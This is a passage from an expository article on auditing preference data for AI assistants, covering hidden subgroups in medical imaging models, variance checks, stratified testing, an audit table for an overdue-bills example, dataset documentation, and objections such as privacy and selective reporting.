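The remedy for a need with no pairs depends on the cause. If nobody with the need used the service, the developer has to recruit people who have it. If everyone with the need got the same reply, the service has to vary its replies. If every reply failed, someone has to write a better one. This check can't find needs missing from the list, and good coverage doesn't rule out confounding.

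### Looking for groups that nobody labelled

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what they call hidden stratification, in which a category contains unrecognized subgroups and a good average can hide poor results in one of them.

One of their examples is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it scores a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it, was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Because 80% of the cases had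 drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whose treatment had already begun. The model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

Reviewers found the drains by reading the model's mistakes, but this method depends on someone noticing a pattern and can easily miss a rare one. An expert can instead list subgroups in advance and label the test cases by subgroup, though this only finds problems in subgroups on the list. This method showed that a hip-fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643 cases but about 4 of the 12 misses.

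Clustering needs less expert time, but it worked on only one of two data sets. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of scans in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering in general can miss variation that seems irrelevant to the task, because networks learn during training to ignore it.

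For preference data, the explained-variance check of Siththaranjan and colleagues offers another lead. If their method predicts a mean score $\mu(a)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(a)$ for each response $a$, the explained share is

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}.$$

Suppose the method recovered the success rates in Log 2 without seeing anyone's need. The two replies have almost the same mean success rate, but the standard deviation across people is 22 points for A and 8 for B. So $r^2$ is close to zero, and A is the response to investigate first. In practice the method learns from comparisons, and comparing only A with B can't separate their variances, so the data must include other responses.

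$r^2$ has no natural pass mark. On the mixed data, this version of the method gave 0.53 and another version gave 0.41, so reviewers should use one version throughout and compare parts of a data set with each other. A rare need may barely change the overall figure, so the list of responses with the widest ranges is more useful. The check also has to run on the original labels, because replacing conflicting labels with a majority vote removes the disagreement and makes $r^2$ look better than it should. The method doesn't measure uncertainty from limited data, so a narrow range doesn't mean there is plenty of evidence.

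### Testing the trained model

The last step tests the model on held-out cases, because a model trained on good labels can still give bad replies if it can't detect the need those labels depend on. A random sample of 100 people like those in Log 2 would include only about 10 in hardship, so the reviewer should sample each need separately. With 50 people per need, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

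People who have the need should label these cases, because they are more likely to notice a useless reply, such as one that lists only aid programs requiring a document they can't get. Answers can depend on who gives them. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked people which racial groups' data a health-insurance model should use, and participants were somewhat more likely to include their own group. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many answers in annotation tasks don't express a real preference. Repeating some cases with the replies in the opposite order would show how stable the labels are.

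Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions because observational data have inherent limits, and comparing the two logs shows why. When the key includes the need, B leads by 5 points for routine cases in Log 1. In Log 2, where a random draw chose the reply, A leads by 4. The 9-point difference is 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the service used to send B to the easier routine cases, or its customers changed. Log 1 alone could not have settled this, even though the key included the need and the stratum held 800 people.

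Continuing to randomize once the answer is clear also leaves more problems unsolved, about 40 for every 100 people in hardship who get A instead of B.

### The audit table for the overdue bills

This table lists the main choices from the example. The last column treats Log 2's success rates as the truth.

| Grouping or combining choice | Reply it favours | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Log 1, no key | A for everyone | people in hardship |
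| Log 1, need in the key | B for everyone | people with routine needs |
| Log 2, no key, one vote per person | A for everyone | people in hardship |
| Log 2, no key, every success paired with every failure of the other reply | B for everyone, narrowly | people with routine needs |
| Log 2, need in the key but not in the prompt, all pairs added up | A for everyone | people in hardship |
| Log 2, need in both the key and the prompt | A for routine, B for hardship | people whose need the assistant misreads |
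| Log 2, strata of 100 cases or fewer dropped | A for everyone | people in hardship |
| Log 2, highest average outcome | B for everyone | people with routine needs |
| Log 2, equal weight per need | B for everyone | people with routine needs |
| Log 2, equal weight per stratum, with routine cases split into 11 | A for everyone | people in hardship |
| Log 2, worst-served need first | B for everyone | people with routine needs |
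| Log 2, gaps divided by the standard deviation | A for everyone | people in hardship |

Sending A to everyone leaves 40 more problems unsolved per 1,000 people than sending each person the better reply for their need, and sending B to everyone leaves 36 more. The totals are close, but the 40 are all among 100 people, while the 36 are spread over 900. Further analysis of the log can't show which is worse.

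*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this column. It assumes that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of fixed features, and shows that a single vector then summarizes a model's effect on everyone's welfare. A designer can use this vector to maximize the average benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. Suppose only 5% of people were in hardship and the assistant couldn't recognize them. Always sending A would give the highest average benefit. But if the designer required that people with either kind of need lose no more than 10 points compared with the better reply for that need, the assistant would have to send B at least 75% of the time, and people with routine needs would lose at least 3 points.

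### A record to publish with the data

Developers seldom publish choices like these. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, for answers to ten questions about alignment. It was often unclear who had chosen the objectives, and developers rarely explained which objective takes priority when objectives conflict. They described fairly well how they collected preference labels, but not how they selected prompts or filtered data.

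Longer forms probably won't fix this. Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing data sets, has an extension with 20 attributes for responsible AI, and the NeurIPS conference requires Croissant for data set submissions. But platforms automatically fill in only the structural fields. *CroissantMiner* (2026) cites a finding that contributors to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, complete the responsible-AI sections of data set cards less than 2% of the time. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that such documents often have no clear purpose and that organizations often have no incentive to write them.

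A single page about the grouping is more realistic, since the pipeline's code already contains many of the answers. This is how it might look for Log 2, with invented details about the review:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Key | Need (routine or hardship), recorded before the reply |
| Omitted features and reasons | Whether the person wrote again, because the reply can change it; region, because it would leave too few hardship cases per stratum; savings, because the log never stored them |
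| Minimum size | 20 people per reply, enough to detect a 40-point difference; a person reviews smaller strata |
| Ranking rule | The reply that resolves a higher share of cases wins; the data set also stores both rates |
| Weights | Each person counts once, with no division by the standard deviation |
| Dropped data | None; otherwise, the number of cases removed, by need and reason |
| Who decided | The product team. Four people who had been behind on a bill asked for a separate stratum for those facing disconnection. The log didn't record this, and now does |
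| Audit result | Removing the need from the key and following the majority changes 100 of 1,000 labels, all for people in hardship |

Some projects already document the human side this well. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that its 3,603 annotators lived in five countries and gives their pay, the collection dates and the exact instructions. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a platform that links every prompt, response and label to its metadata, which would make much of the record easy to generate.

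The "who decided" entry should also say what the team did with the advice it got. In the health-insurance study by Simson and colleagues, 517 people, mostly visitors to a music website, made design choices for a hypothetical model. About half agreed on which racial groups' data to use, and the most popular way of testing the model avoided the common shortcut of merging all minorities into one group. But the second most popular choice of data was to use only White people's, and participants split almost evenly between two definitions of fairness. Public input can help a team avoid bad practices such as merging minorities, but deciding by majority vote can also exclude a minority. Simson and colleagues also warn that organizations may acknowledge such input while giving it little influence.

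### Objections to the audit

Privacy is the most serious objection. A log that records hardship, illness or ethnicity can leak, and a lender could use it against the people in it. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive details in a small audit set from volunteers and only a stratum code in the main log. Exact counts may identify people in tiny groups, but leaving those groups out would hide the needs that the coverage check is meant to find. Publishing "fewer than 10" for such groups is a reasonable compromise. Methods such as CAPRA, from *Beyond Metadata* (2026), look for subgroups when the fields that would define them are missing, but someone still has to work out what the people in a flagged group have in common.

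A company could also game the audit by choosing which keys to test. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 versions of a health-insurance model and evaluated each one in 28 ways, for example by merging racial minorities or testing on a single city. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score, which runs from 0 to 1, varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. Part of that variation probably comes from tiny groups, where a few people can create a large gap, but groups based on rare needs have the same problem. In a preference audit, a company could test ten nearly identical keys and report that almost no labels changed. Publishing the result for each key separately removes the benefit of adding near-duplicates. Outsiders can also help choose the keys, and *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) is a tutorial on doing this for research data.

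The first two checks need no training, so compute is less of a problem for them. Retraining a language model under every key would take a lot of compute, but reviewers can limit it to keys that change labels. They can also use sampling. A random 1% of the 61,440 models was enough to identify the most influential design choices, with a correlation of 0.996 with the full analysis. The ranking of all the choices was much less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.53. A small sample could easily misjudge a choice that affects only a rare need, so sampling can't replace a direct test for each need.

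Precise numbers can make a value judgment look like a measurement. The figure of "40 unsolved problems" is based on only 50 people in hardship per reply, and its 95% interval runs from about 22 to 58. It also does not reflect how much each person had at stake. The record should give the interval and explain what the number leaves out. Omitting the number would be worse, because the pipeline would still favour one reply and the people affected would have nothing specific to dispute.
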